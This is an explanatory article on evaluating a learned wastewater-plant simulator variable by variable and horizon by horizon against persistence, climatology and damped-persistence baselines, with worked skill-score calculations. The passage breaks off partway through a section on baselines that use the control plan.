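# Judging a learned simulator variable by variable and horizon by horizon against persistence forecasts

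## Learned simulators, forecast errors and skill scores

A learned simulator is a computer model that predicts how a physical system, such as a treatment plant, a patient, a robot arm or the atmosphere, will behave over the coming minutes, hours or days. Its builders fit it to recordings of the system instead of writing down the physics or chemistry. Operators can use it to test a plan before trying the plan on the real system. Engineers often call a simulator of one particular installation a digital twin. Someone has to decide which of a simulator's predictions are good enough to act on. Meteorologists have faced the same problem with weather forecasts since the 1880s, and most of the tools for judging predictions come from them.

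Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, built a learned simulator for a wastewater plant near Copenhagen, and their set-up shows the usual parts. The quantities the simulator predicts are the state variables, written $x$: at this plant they include the concentrations of ammonium and dissolved oxygen. The quantities the operator sets are the control inputs, $u$, such as valve positions and the target level (setpoint) for oxygen. Influences that nobody at the plant chooses, such as the inflow of sewage and its temperature, are the outside drivers, $w$. Given a record of all of these up to the present time $T$, a plan for the controls over the next $H$ steps and a forecast of the outside drivers over the same stretch, the simulator returns

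$$p_\theta\left(x_{T+1:T+H} \mid \text{record up to } T,\; u_{T+1:T+H},\; w_{T+1:T+H}\right),$$

that is, a probability distribution over the path of the state variables. Many simulators return only a single best-guess path, and the error measures below need no more than that. The distance from the last measurement to a predicted moment is the prediction's horizon, which meteorologists call lead time.

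A simulator takes the operators' plan for tomorrow as an input, so an operator can enter two plans and compare the two predicted paths. An ordinary forecaster of ammonium has to guess what the operators will do, or ignore it.

A simulator also has to run a long way without help. In one-step prediction the model sees a fresh measurement before each new guess. In a rollout there are no fresh measurements, so the model's own prediction for step 1 becomes its starting point for step 2, and so on. Suppose a concentration starts at 10 and really falls by 1.0% per step, while the fitted model has it falling by 1.5%. The first prediction is off by only 0.05. After 100 steps the true value is about 3.7, the rollout has reached 2.2, and the error is some 29 times larger than at the start. (After 1,000 steps both are practically zero and the error has vanished, so errors in a rollout don't always grow.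 It depends on the system.)

Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rollout will be accurate. Simethy and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for disagreement between one long prediction and the same stretch predicted in two pieces. Removing the penalty made almost no difference to the error at 100 steps but raised it by 11.7% at 1,000, so tests at short horizons alone would have made the penalty seem unnecessary.

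### Measuring error

Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the predicted value and $x_i$ for the observed value in case $i$ of $N$. Three averages of the misses are in common use, the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{x}_i - x_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

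MAE and RMSE are in the units of the quantity itself, while MSE is in squared units. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, illustrates them with ten daily temperature forecasts that missed by 6, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 °C. The misses add up to 28, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. Their squares add up to 100, so the MSE is 10 °C² and the RMSE is 3.2 °C. The 6-degree miss alone accounts for 36 of that 100. The main practical difference between MAE and RMSE is that RMSE gives large misses much more weight. The Working Group warns that this can favor timid forecasts, since a forecaster who stays near the middle of the range rarely misses by a lot.

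The 3.2 °C error alone does not show whether the forecasts were good. It would be a poor result in a place where the temperature barely changes from day to day, but might be an excellent one in a changeable spring.

### Skill relative to a naive forecast

The usual remedy is to score a forecast that needs no model at all on the same cases. The simplest is persistence, the forecast that the last observed value will not change. Over the last nine of those ten days, taking them as consecutive, "same as yesterday" has an RMSE of 5.3 °C against 2.7 °C for the real forecasts (author's calculation from the published values). The skill score turns the comparison into one number:

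$$SS = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}},$$

where $E$ is whichever error measure the evaluator has chosen. A perfect forecast scores 1. Zero means that the model did no better than the naive forecast, and a negative score means that it did worse, with no lower limit. The score can also be read as a fraction of the distance to perfection: *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring.

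For the temperature forecasts the score is 0.49 if $E$ is RMSE, 0.74 if it is MSE and 0.46 if it is MAE (author's calculation). The forecasts are the same each time, so a skill score without its error measure is hard to interpret. RMSE and MSE can at least never disagree about the sign, because

$$SS_{\text{RMSE}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - SS_{\text{MSE}}},$$

and each is zero exactly when the other is. MAE can disagree with both of them, for instance when a model is usually closer than persistence but now and then misses badly.

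A small error can go with terrible skill. Take an invented case in which the concentration of suspended solids in a tank stands at 4.00 grams per litre when the rollout begins and then hardly moves:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.02 | 4.00 | |
| Simulator | 4.05 | 4.04 | 4.06 | 4.07 | 0.051 |
| Persistence | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.012 |

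The simulator's error for solids concentration is only about 1.3% of the level, but the error of persistence is 0.3%. The simulator's skill score on RMSE is therefore 1 − 0.051/0.012, or about −3.2, and an operator would do better to use the latest sensor reading. Suppose ammonium falls from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and 2 milligrams per litre while the simulator predicts 5.5, 4.6, 3.7 and 2.8. The simulator's RMSE is 0.66, nearly thirteen times its RMSE for solids. Persistence, which keeps predicting 6, has an RMSE of 2.74, so the simulator's skill score is 0.76. The simulator has a much lower raw error for solids than for ammonium, but it improves on persistence only for ammonium.

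The −3.2 is sensitive to small changes because it is a ratio with a very small denominator. If the solids had fluctuated twice as much and the simulator's error had stayed the same, the score would have been about −1.1. The Working Group likewise warns that skill scores can be unstable on small samples. Negative skill means only that the simulator has added nothing to the last reading. It doesn't make the prediction harmful, since an error of 0.05 grams per litre may be well within what the operator can tolerate.

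Measuring forecasts against a naive baseline goes back to a dispute over tornado forecasts, which Murphy (1996) reconstructs in *The Finley Affair*. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had 95 wrong forecasts and the constant "no" had 51, which gives a skill score of −0.86 (author's calculation). Gilbert proposed crediting a forecaster only with successes beyond those expected by chance, which he called "skill". CAWCR's page *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives Finley's improvement over random guessing as 36%. Whether his forecasts have positive or negative skill therefore depends on which naive forecast they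 are compared with.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle saw a fallacy in "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions", and thought that correcting such an average for chance only made its worthlessness harder to see. A single error score for a simulator with several outputs also averages over different kinds of predictions.

Allan Murphy, who wrote that history, also did much to establish the modern vocabulary. Accuracy is the level of agreement between forecast and observation. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, and it is a separate concept because some weather is easier to predict. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes that the reference is usually persistence or climatology, the long-run average, but can also combine the two, as in damped persistence, where the last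 value drifts back towards that average. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated the quality of a forecast, its match with what happened, from its value, the benefit to decision makers who use it. The Working Group's example of quality without value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

### The Avedøre plant and its simulator

The Avedøre plant, run by the utility BIOFOS, treats sewage with a pollution load equivalent to that of 350,000 people. It uses an alternating activated sludge process. Bacteria in the tanks turn ammonium into nitrate while blowers supply air, and turn nitrate into nitrogen gas while the air is off. The phase changes every two to three hours. Nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas with about 265 times the warming potential of carbon dioxide, can escape during the process. Too little air can leave ammonium in the outflow and cause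 spikes of nitrous oxide, while too much wastes electricity.

*Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment* (Hansen, Rani and colleagues, 2024) contains measurements from the plant from June 2022 to June 2024. Simethy and colleagues took 906,815 time steps from one tank, with five state variables, six control inputs and five outside drivers.

| State variable | Normal range | Why it matters |
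|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 0.1–12 mg/L | main target for compliance in the outflow |
| Nitrate | 0.5–10 mg/L | shows how well nitrogen removal is working |
| Nitrous oxide | 0–2 mg/L | greenhouse gas; about 35% of readings are zero |
| Dissolved oxygen | 0.5–2.0 mg/L | held in a narrow band by the aeration system |
| Suspended solids | recorded in g/L | tracks the load of solids |

Like most plant data, these are irregular and incomplete. Readings usually come every two minutes but can be up to twenty minutes apart. About 43% of the values are missing, rising to 57% for nitrous oxide. Some valve records have gaps of up to 21 days.

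The simulator, CCSS-RS (Continuous Controlled State-Space Model with Regime Switching), has 6.9 million fitted parameters. It first reads the last 512 time steps, about 17 hours at two minutes a step (author's calculation; the paper puts it at 8 to 10), and compresses them into an internal estimate of the plant's condition. Missing readings are not filled in. Instead, the model receives a flag for each gap and the time since the last real value. It then rolls forward, using the planned controls and the forecast drivers to update its internal estimate at every step. A router shifts weight among three sub-models as the plant's operating regime changes. The model outputs a heavy-tailed probability distribution for each state variable, so that extreme readings don't distort the fit, and a separate probability that nitrous oxide is exactly zero. A rollout of 1,000 steps takes 1.2 seconds on an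 ordinary processor, fast enough to try a handful of plans before a shift.

The simulator's builders intend it for an operator who has two aeration plans for the next shift and wants to know how ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen will develop over the next 12 to 36 hours under each, and whether the difference is large enough to matter. A rollout of a thousand steps covers about 33.3 hours at the usual sampling interval, which is most of that range.

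CCSS-RS's main result is an RMSE of 0.696 at 1,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 test windows. The closest outside competitors, two sizes of a neural controlled differential equation (a network designed for irregularly sampled data), scored 1.155 and 1.279, and two simplified versions of CCSS-RS scored 1.003 and 1.066. The full model's RMSE was 0.661 on a different sample of 5,000 windows and averaged 0.708 over three training runs. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026), a follow-up on the same plant, reports a mean of 0.644 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.045. These differences are too small to change the ranking.

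The 0.696 doesn't help the operator much, though. It pools five quantities, one in grams per litre and the rest in milligrams per litre, and it pools the first few minutes of a rollout with the thirty-third hour. It also comes from rollouts under the controls the plant actually used, while the operator is choosing between plans, at most one of which will be carried out. Comparing it with the competitors' results doesn't help much either. In the example windows that Simethy and colleagues plot, both neural controlled differential equations predict nearly flat lines for all five variables, so beating them by 40 to 46% may mean little more than beating a flat line, and that line may not start from the latest measurement. An operator who knows only the 0.696 can't tell whether to trust the predicted ammonium curve at hour 20 more than the last sensor reading.

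## Stating the operational question as quantities, horizons and tolerances

An evaluator can compute a skill score for every cell, meaning one state variable at one horizon. CCSS-RS predicts five variables over 1,000 steps, so it has 5,000 cells, most of which are irrelevant to any one decision. The operator and the evaluator should choose the relevant cells before they see any scores, because afterwards they may be tempted to conclude that the cells with good scores were the ones that mattered.

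### From a decision to a list of cells

The operator first needs to know which horizons count. Nothing in the plan can affect the plant until the plan is in force and the plant has responded, so the first relevant horizon is the time to act plus the time the action takes to have an effect. The last one depends on when the operator can next change course:

$$h_{\text{first}} = t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}}, \qquad h_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{revise}} + t_{\text{effect}}.$$

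Suppose the operator compares two aeration plans one hour before an eight-hour shift, and ammonium takes about three hours to respond to a change in airflow. If the next shift can choose a new plan, the relevant cells run from hour 4 to hour 12. If the plan has to stand for a full day, they run to hour 28. In Millner and Heyen's (2017) economic model, the lead times that need accuracy depend on the decision and on whether the decision maker can adjust it later. An operator can reverse a setpoint at the next shift, but a plant that loses its ammonium-consuming bacteria may need weeks to regrow them, so a decision that risks this calls for accuracy much further out.

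Stating horizons in hours is safer than stating them in steps. Simethy and colleagues report the effects of alternative plans at steps 300 and 1,000, which are 10 and 33 hours ahead at two minutes a step. But in their plan-ranking example they equate 21 steps with about 20 minutes, which would put step 300 only about five hours ahead (author's calculation).

The next step is to identify which feature of the predicted curve the decision depends on. If the plant's permit limits the daily average of ammonium, the operator needs the average. If it limits every sample, the operator needs the peak, or at least whether the peak exceeds the limit. If both plans comfortably satisfy the permit, the operator needs only their ranking.

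The tolerance is the size of error that would change the decision. When the decision depends on a limit, the tolerance is the distance between the predicted value and the limit. If the limit is 8 mg/L, an error of 2 mg/L doesn't matter when the predicted peak is 5 mg/L, but could change the decision when it is 7 mg/L. When comparing plans, let $m$ be the smallest improvement worth switching for, and suppose the operator switches whenever the predicted improvement is at least $m$. If the error in the predicted difference stays below $m$, the operator will never switch to a plan that brings no improvement or pass over one that brings $2m$ or more. For true improvements between 0 and $2m$, the operator can still choose wrongly, but less is at stake.

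The two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. A breach of the permit is usually worse than a higher electricity bill, so an operator might accept several false warnings of high ammonium to avoid one miss. (The ratio of the two costs can even fix how probable an event must be before it is worth acting, as ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* explains for weather warnings.)

For the aeration-plan question, the list might look like this. The horizons come from the example above, with oxygen starting earlier because it responds to air within minutes. The limit and tolerances are invented, since only the plant's staff could set real ones.

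| Quantity | Hours ahead | Feature | Error that would change the decision | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium | 4–12 | average, difference between plans | 0.5 mg/L | choosing the plan that leaves more in the outflow |
| Ammonium | 4–12 | peak, against a limit of 8 mg/L | distance from predicted peak to limit | missing a breach |
| Nitrate | 4–12 | average, difference between plans | 1 mg/L | overlooking a rise caused by longer aeration |
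| Nitrous oxide | 4–12 | 95th percentile, difference between plans | 0.2 mg/L | choosing the plan with higher emissions |
| Dissolved oxygen | 1–9 | time outside 0.5–2.0 mg/L | 0.2 mg/L | running short of air |

These rows cover about a fifth of the simulator's 5,000 cells (author's calculation). They don't include suspended solids, so poor predictions of solids wouldn't count against the simulator here.

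Simethy and colleagues set no such tolerances, but they argue that the ammonium error, about 0.8 mg/L at 1,000 steps, is small enough to tell materially different futures apart, given a normal range that reaches 12 mg/L. I think most operators would instead compare the error with the difference between plans, because their choice depends on that difference. In the simulator's what-if runs, moving the oxygen setpoint up or down by 0.2 mg/L shifted predicted ammonium by 0.5 to 2.3, and seven of the eight shifts were larger than 0.8. Opening a valve by a further ten percentage points shifted it by less than 0.07. (The shifts are reported without a unit, and I assume mg/L.) An error of 0.8 therefore allows some comparison of setpoints but none of valve positions. This figure may overstate the error in such comparisons, because errors common to both plans cancel when the operator subtracts one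 prediction from the other. However, nobody has checked the predicted shifts against the real plant.

The same paper's ranking of eight candidate plans is more sensitive to small changes in the predictions. It combines average ammonium (weight 0.40), the 95th percentile of nitrous oxide (0.25), violations of the oxygen band (0.20) and the plan's departure from what the plant actually did (0.15), which needs no prediction. Each criterion is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the eight plans, and lower scores are better. The best two plans scored 0.150 and 0.168, and they would have tied if the second plan's average ammonium had been about 0.04 lower (author's calculation). Their predicted averages are 0.18 and 0.39, so an operator who wouldn't switch plans for less than 0.5 mg/L has no reason to prefer the winner on ammonium.

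### A different question for the same simulator

Now suppose the operator wants enough warning of a nitrous oxide spike in the next few hours to change the air supply. It might take 15 minutes to confirm a warning and adjust the blowers, and another half an hour for the tank to respond. The process changes phase every two to three hours, so that is a natural time for the next review. The relevant cells are nitrous oxide from about 45 minutes to three hours ahead, and they barely overlap with the first list.

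The operator wants to know whether the concentration will cross some level and roughly when, so the tolerance is better stated in counts and minutes than in milligrams. It specifies how many spikes out of ten the simulator may miss, how many false alarms the staff will accept, and how late a warning may come. When the simulator misses a spike, the plant releases a potent greenhouse gas. False alarms waste some electricity or reduce nitrogen removal somewhat, and after enough of them the staff will probably start ignoring the warnings.

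In the published results, from a sample of 64 test windows, the simulator's predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen stayed ahead of persistence over the whole 33-hour rollout, while those of nitrous oxide and solids did not meet the paper's criterion. This is encouraging for most of the aeration list, though nitrous oxide carries a quarter of the weight in the plan ranking. It is discouraging for the spike question but does not settle it, because a simulator with a poor average error can still give useful warning of spikes. Settling it would require a count of hits and misses one to three hours ahead. The paper's error curves do not provide this, because they start with a rollout of 100 steps, about 3.3 hours, and pool all five variables.

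### Quality and value

The two lists also show why Murphy separated a forecast's quality from its value. An evaluator can measure quality without knowing who will use the forecast, but value depends on a user with a choice to make. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions. In his essay, Murphy also describes a third kind of goodness, consistency, the match between what forecasters issue and what they believe.

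A lower error does not always make a simulator more useful. Murphy warned that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear and may not even be monotonic, unless one remembers that quality has many aspects. Suppose one simulator predicts ammonium exactly 1 mg/L too high at every moment under every plan, and another has random errors averaging 0.5 mg/L. The first has the larger error, but it gets every difference between plans exactly right, so it is better for choosing among them. The second is probably better for judging whether a peak will cross a limit, until someone notices the first simulator's constant error and subtracts it.

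The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots. It would score poorly on most standard measures, but a forecaster writing a public warning for the region might find it very valuable. Missing fog at an airport is expensive, so deliberately overforecasting it can be justified even though squared-error scores penalize this heavily.

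### The same step in credibility standards

Engineers and regulators who accept computer models as evidence have written a similar first step into their rules. For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) did so in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. Its central requirement is that a model's credibility be "commensurate with the degree to which the computational model is relied on" in a decision and with "the consequences of that decision being incorrect". According to seminar slides from CompBioMed, a European project in computational medicine, the team writes down the question of interest, then the context of use (what the model will do in answering it), then the model risk. It then sets credibility goals and plans its tests.

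The 2018 edition is still current. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) adds a worked example about the tibial tray, a component of artificial knees. The engineers want to know which size of tray would do worst in a fatigue test, so they presumably need a correct ranking of the sizes more than exact stresses.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) credits V&V 40 for the first three steps of its scheme for AI models in drug applications, set out in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). In step 1, the company should describe "the specific question, decision, or concern being addressed by the AI model". In step 2, it should describe in detail "what will be modeled and how model outputs will be ...", and say whether other evidence will also be used. Step 3 is to assess model risk, which combines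 the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision.

FDA illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The consequence is still high, but the influence is low, so FDA rates the risk as medium. At the Avedøre plant, the simulator's influence would be high if operators set the oxygen by its output alone, and lower if an engineer checked the chosen plan by other means. The consequence of excess ammonium would be the same either way, because FDA's consequence rating doesn't depend on how the model is used.

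The FDA asks for stricter performance criteria where the risk is higher, but its first three steps don't include a horizon or a tolerance, so anyone who follows them for a simulator still has to add both.

The FDA document is also only a draft, and even a final version would be a recommendation. The US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported that the agency's drug center planned at the time to issue guidance on AI, but Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that leadership turnover had made the pace uncertain. The US National Academies' 2024 report on digital twins, which sets out a research agenda and is not a standard, likewise recommends that a twin have enough fidelity for its purpose.

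### When nobody can state a tolerance

This assumes that the operator can give numbers, and many can't. An experienced operator may know when a curve looks worrying but not whether an error of 0.5 or 1.0 mg/L is too much. The right tolerance also changes from day to day, since an error that is harmless when ammonium is low may be serious near the limit. If an evaluator presses a reluctant operator for a tolerance, the answer could be little better than a guess.

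People can often describe their decisions even when they can't state their tolerances. Stewart, Pielke and Nath studied how snow-removal managers use weather information, and they argue that a detailed understanding of users' needs and decisions comes from systematic study. At a treatment plant, an evaluator could show operators pairs of past ammonium curves and ask in which cases they would have changed the plan. The differences at which most of them would have changed it give a rough value for $m$. This takes time, and what operators say on a quiet afternoon may differ from what they would do at four in the morning.

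The evaluator can also try a range of tolerances and see whether the verdict changes, which may make it unnecessary to settle on one. Suppose the simulator's error for ammonium is 0.8 mg/L. If operators' tolerances lie between 1 and 2 mg/L, the simulator passes at all of them and the disagreement doesn't matter. If they lie between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L, the verdict depends on which operator is right, so that tolerance is worth more effort to pin down.

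The last resort is to restrict the simulator's use. Simethy and colleagues call their plan ranking "scenario screening support" and have an engineer review the plans the simulator favors before any change is made to the plant. This reduces the simulator's influence, which makes loose tolerances easier to defend, but tolerances are still needed because the engineer reviews only the plans that pass the screening. If the simulator wrongly ranks a good plan seventh out of eight, nobody is likely to look at it again, and the mistake will never show up in the plant's records.

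## Choosing the naive forecast to beat

Once the cells are chosen, the evaluator needs a naive forecast to compare with the simulator in each one. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as it did for Finley's tornado forecasts. Persistence is the obvious candidate because it needs only the latest reading. It is usually hard to beat a few minutes ahead and much easier to beat a day ahead, so a simulator's skill relative to persistence can rise with horizon just because persistence gets worse.

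### Expected errors of three naive forecasts

Suppose a state variable is stationary, so its mean μ and variance s² stay the same over time. Let r be its autocorrelation at horizon h, the correlation between its value now and its value h later. For most variables, r is close to 1 at short horizons and falls towards 0 at long ones.

Persistence predicts that the value at time t will still hold at time t + h. Its expected squared error is

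$$E\left[(x_{t+h} - x_t)^2\right] = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r).$$

Both values scatter around the average, which contributes s² twice, and the correlation between them takes some of that away.

Climatology predicts μ every time, so its expected squared error is the variance, s².

Damped persistence predicts μ + r(x_t − μ). If ammonium averages 4 mg/L, the last reading is 8 and r is 0.5, it predicts 6. More generally, an evaluator could put any weight a on the last reading's distance from the average, and the expected squared error would be s²(1 − 2ar + a²). Persistence is the case a = 1 and climatology the case a = 0. The error is smallest at a = r, where it equals

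$$s^2(1-r^2).$$

Persistence therefore beats climatology only when 2(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r is above 0.5. Damped persistence is at least as good as both at every horizon if the estimates of r and μ are good. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) arrives at the same formula for sunlight, and recommends plain persistence for series that vary little and climatology where the autocorrelation is close to zero.

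| Autocorrelation r | Persistence, MSE | Climatology, MSE | Damped persistence, MSE | Skill of damped persistence against persistence (MSE) | The same on RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 s² | s² | 0.0975 s² | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | s² | s² | 0.75 s² | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 2 s² | s² | s² | 0.5 | 0.29 |

### Free skill at long horizons

The skill scores in the table follow from dividing one error by the other:

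$$SS = 1 - \frac{s^2(1-r^2)}{2s^2(1-r)} = 1 - \frac{1+r}{2} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

Damped persistence does not model bacteria, airflow or valves, yet its skill against persistence is positive whenever r is below 1, and it grows as r falls. If the autocorrelation of ammonium halved every five hours (an invented rate), damped persistence would have a skill of 0.06 at one hour, 0.25 at five, 0.38 at ten and 0.49 at 33. Someone who saw that curve for a simulator might conclude that the simulator was especially good at long horizons.

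If the evaluator knows r, a published score against persistence is easy to convert into a score against damped persistence. On MSE,

$$SS_{\text{damped}} = 1 - \frac{2\,(1 - SS_{\text{pers}})}{1+r}.$$

Suppose a simulator has a skill of 0.30 against persistence. Damped persistence is a different baseline, which multiplies the last observed departure from the long-run average by r, the variable's autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. Against it, the same simulator has a skill of 0.28 where r is 0.95, zero where r is 0.4, and −0.40 where r is zero. In that last case, the plant's long-run average would be a better forecast than the simulator's.

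This affects how to read Simethy and colleagues' finding that their simulator's forecasts of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen beat persistence for 33 hours, because persistence is the only naive forecast in that comparison. If the autocorrelation has died out by hour 33, a forecast of the average would also beat persistence there, with an RMSE skill of 0.29. (The paper compares errors accumulated from the start of the rollout, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.) The paper's criterion includes a partial safeguard, which requires the simulator's normalized RMSE to stay within one "training-scale unit". If that unit is the standard deviation of the training data, the requirement roughly amounts to being no worse than climatology. This safeguard helps least at middle horizons, where damped persistence is clearly better than both persistence and climatology.

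Oxygen probably needs the most caution. It rises and falls with the plant's phases, so r may well be negative half a cycle ahead. At r = −0.5, the free skill is 0.75.

In 1992, Murphy argued for using the best mixture of climatology and persistence as the reference. Forecasters already accepted that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and the mixture is more accurate than either forecast alone. Meteorologists had known the relevant results for some thirty years, and Murphy was surprised at how little they had changed practice. He warned that many types of operational weather forecast would get lower skill scores against the combined reference.

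Solar forecasters have since adopted the idea. *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) compared the candidates over a year at 32 sites around the world and recommended the mixture. In *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022) tested hourly data from four sites in South America. The mixture had a lower RMSE than the other naive forecasts at every horizon and came close to a regression on the last five readings. The ranking was different on absolute error, where persistence was competitive for up to about three hours. In *Potential root mean square error skill score*, Mayer and Yang (2024) explain that this can happen because the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes squared error while the median minimizes absolute error. An evaluator who reports skill on MAE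 should therefore also tune the reference for MAE.

Damping sometimes makes almost no difference. *Too Rare to Learn* (Islam, 2026) tested a learned simulator that predicts the next day's surface temperature and salinity in the Bay of Bengal, and checked whether persistence was a fair baseline. Against persistence, climatology scored −2.84 and damped persistence, with a weight of 0.97 on the last value, scored +0.010. The formulas above with r = 0.97 give −3.1 and +0.008 on RMSE (author's calculation), which is close to the measured scores. The better version of the simulator scored between 0.05 and 0.16 over three training runs, more than damping could explain.

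The formulas fail when a variable has no stable average. Stock indices drift, and so can measurements from a plant whose load or bacteria change over the year. Climatology's error then grows by the square of the shift in the average, while persistence starts from the current level, so it is hardly affected. Just after a plant changes how it operates, persistence may therefore be the strongest naive forecast even at horizons where the table suggests otherwise.

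### High NSE or R² from memory alone

Hydrologists usually report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is one minus the model's MSE divided by the variance of the observations. That makes it a skill score whose naive forecast is the observed average. (The average comes from the test period itself, which no forecaster could have known in advance, so NSE is slightly stricter than skill against climatology.) Modelers in other fields often report the same quantity as R². Dividing both errors in the persistence skill score by the variance gives

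$$SS_{\text{pers}} = 1 - \frac{1 - NSE}{1 - NSE_{\text{pers}}},$$

where NSE_pers is the efficiency that persistence achieves on the same data.

For a stationary variable with autocorrelation r at the forecast horizon, persistence has an NSE of 2r − 1. If r is 0.98, which is plausible for a slow variable a few minutes ahead, persistence has an NSE of 0.96. A simulator with an NSE of 0.95 is then worse than persistence despite its high NSE, with a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.04, or −0.25. At a horizon where r has fallen to 0.3, persistence has an NSE of −0.4, and a simulator with an NSE of only 0.30 has a skill of 0.5. Damped persistence, which uses only the current value and the mean, has an NSE of r². A simulator improves on it only if its NSE is above r² at that horizon, which is 0.96 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

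Cheng, Lien and colleagues (2016) showed that a real-time flood forecasting model with good efficiency can be worse than persistence when successive flows are highly correlated. They proposed judging models on the coefficients of efficiency and persistence together. Sea temperatures are also correlated from one day to the next. Doshi, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling*, note that a model's RMSE for daily sea temperature can look excellent even if the model just reproduces the previous day's field.

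A high correlation between predictions and observations is open to the same objection. Mayer and Yang show that, once a forecast has been rescaled to minimize its squared error, its skill against damped persistence depends only on two correlations:

$$SS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-r^2}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and observations. A correlation of 0.90 sounds strong, but where r is 0.92 the score is −0.11 (author's calculation). The formula flatters forecasts with a large constant error, because the rescaling removes it, so a positive value shows only what the simulator could achieve after correction.

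NSE is also hard to compare across variables or places. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) cites a study of American rivers in which NSE varied widely between sites even though the models had similar MSE. NSE divides MSE by the variance of the observations, so a river with steady flow can get a low NSE even when the errors are small, just as a steady solids concentration can produce a low skill score.

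### Naive forecasts for particular kinds of variable

**Variables with a daily or yearly rhythm.** Sewage arrives in a daily pattern, so "the same as this hour yesterday" may beat "the same as now". Its expected squared error is 2s²(1 − r₂₄), where r₂₄ is the autocorrelation at 24 hours, and this is lower than the error of "the same as now" when r₂₄ is greater than r at the forecast horizon. For a forecast 30 hours ahead, the matching hour one day before the target hasn't happened yet, so the forecast must use the value from two days before. Climatology can also follow the rhythm by using the average for each hour of the day or month of the year, and damping then applies to the departure from that average. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which tests AI weather models on forecasts weeks ahead, uses a damped-persistence baseline of this kind. The baseline subtracts the normal value for the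 starting date, shrinks what remains and adds it to the normal value for the target date.

For a variable that is changing steadily, such as the position of a moving robot arm, a better naive forecast than persistence is that it keeps changing at its current rate. Some learned robot simulators fail to beat even that. This forecast only works over short horizons, partly because it magnifies sensor noise. If the rate comes from the last two readings, the noise in a forecast ten steps ahead is about 15 times the noise in one reading (author's calculation, assuming independent errors). Estimating the rate over several readings reduces this noise.

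Forecasting a variable that oscillates requires both its current value and its current rate of change. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* derives a forecast that uses both, *damped harmonic persistence*, for a slowly oscillating ocean current, and fits the frequency and damping from the autocorrelation. Unlike damped persistence, it can predict that a departure from the average will grow before it shrinks. It might suit oxygen at a plant with regular phases, but the plan already gives the phases, so the average oxygen level at the same point in earlier phases would probably be a simpler and better forecast.

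**Variables with a known outside cause.** A solar panel's output changes through the day as the sun moves, and this change can be predicted without a learned model. Solar forecasters therefore use smart persistence, which holds the clear-sky index (the ratio of actual output to the output under a cloudless sky) constant. If a plant produces 60 kW at ten o'clock, when a clear sky would give 80 kW, the index is 0.75. If a clear sky would give 100 kW at noon, smart persistence predicts 75 kW for noon and plain persistence predicts 60 kW. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes a day-ahead version that carries over the index from 48 hours earlier. The same method works for other variables if the known cause has a simple effect on them.

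**Variables that respond to the plan.** None of the naive forecasts so far uses the planned control inputs or the forecast of the outside drivers. Beating them may only show that the aeration schedule is informative. A linear model that also gets the plan is a fairer opponent:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = b_0 + b_1 x_t + b_2 \bar{u} + b_3 \bar{w},$$

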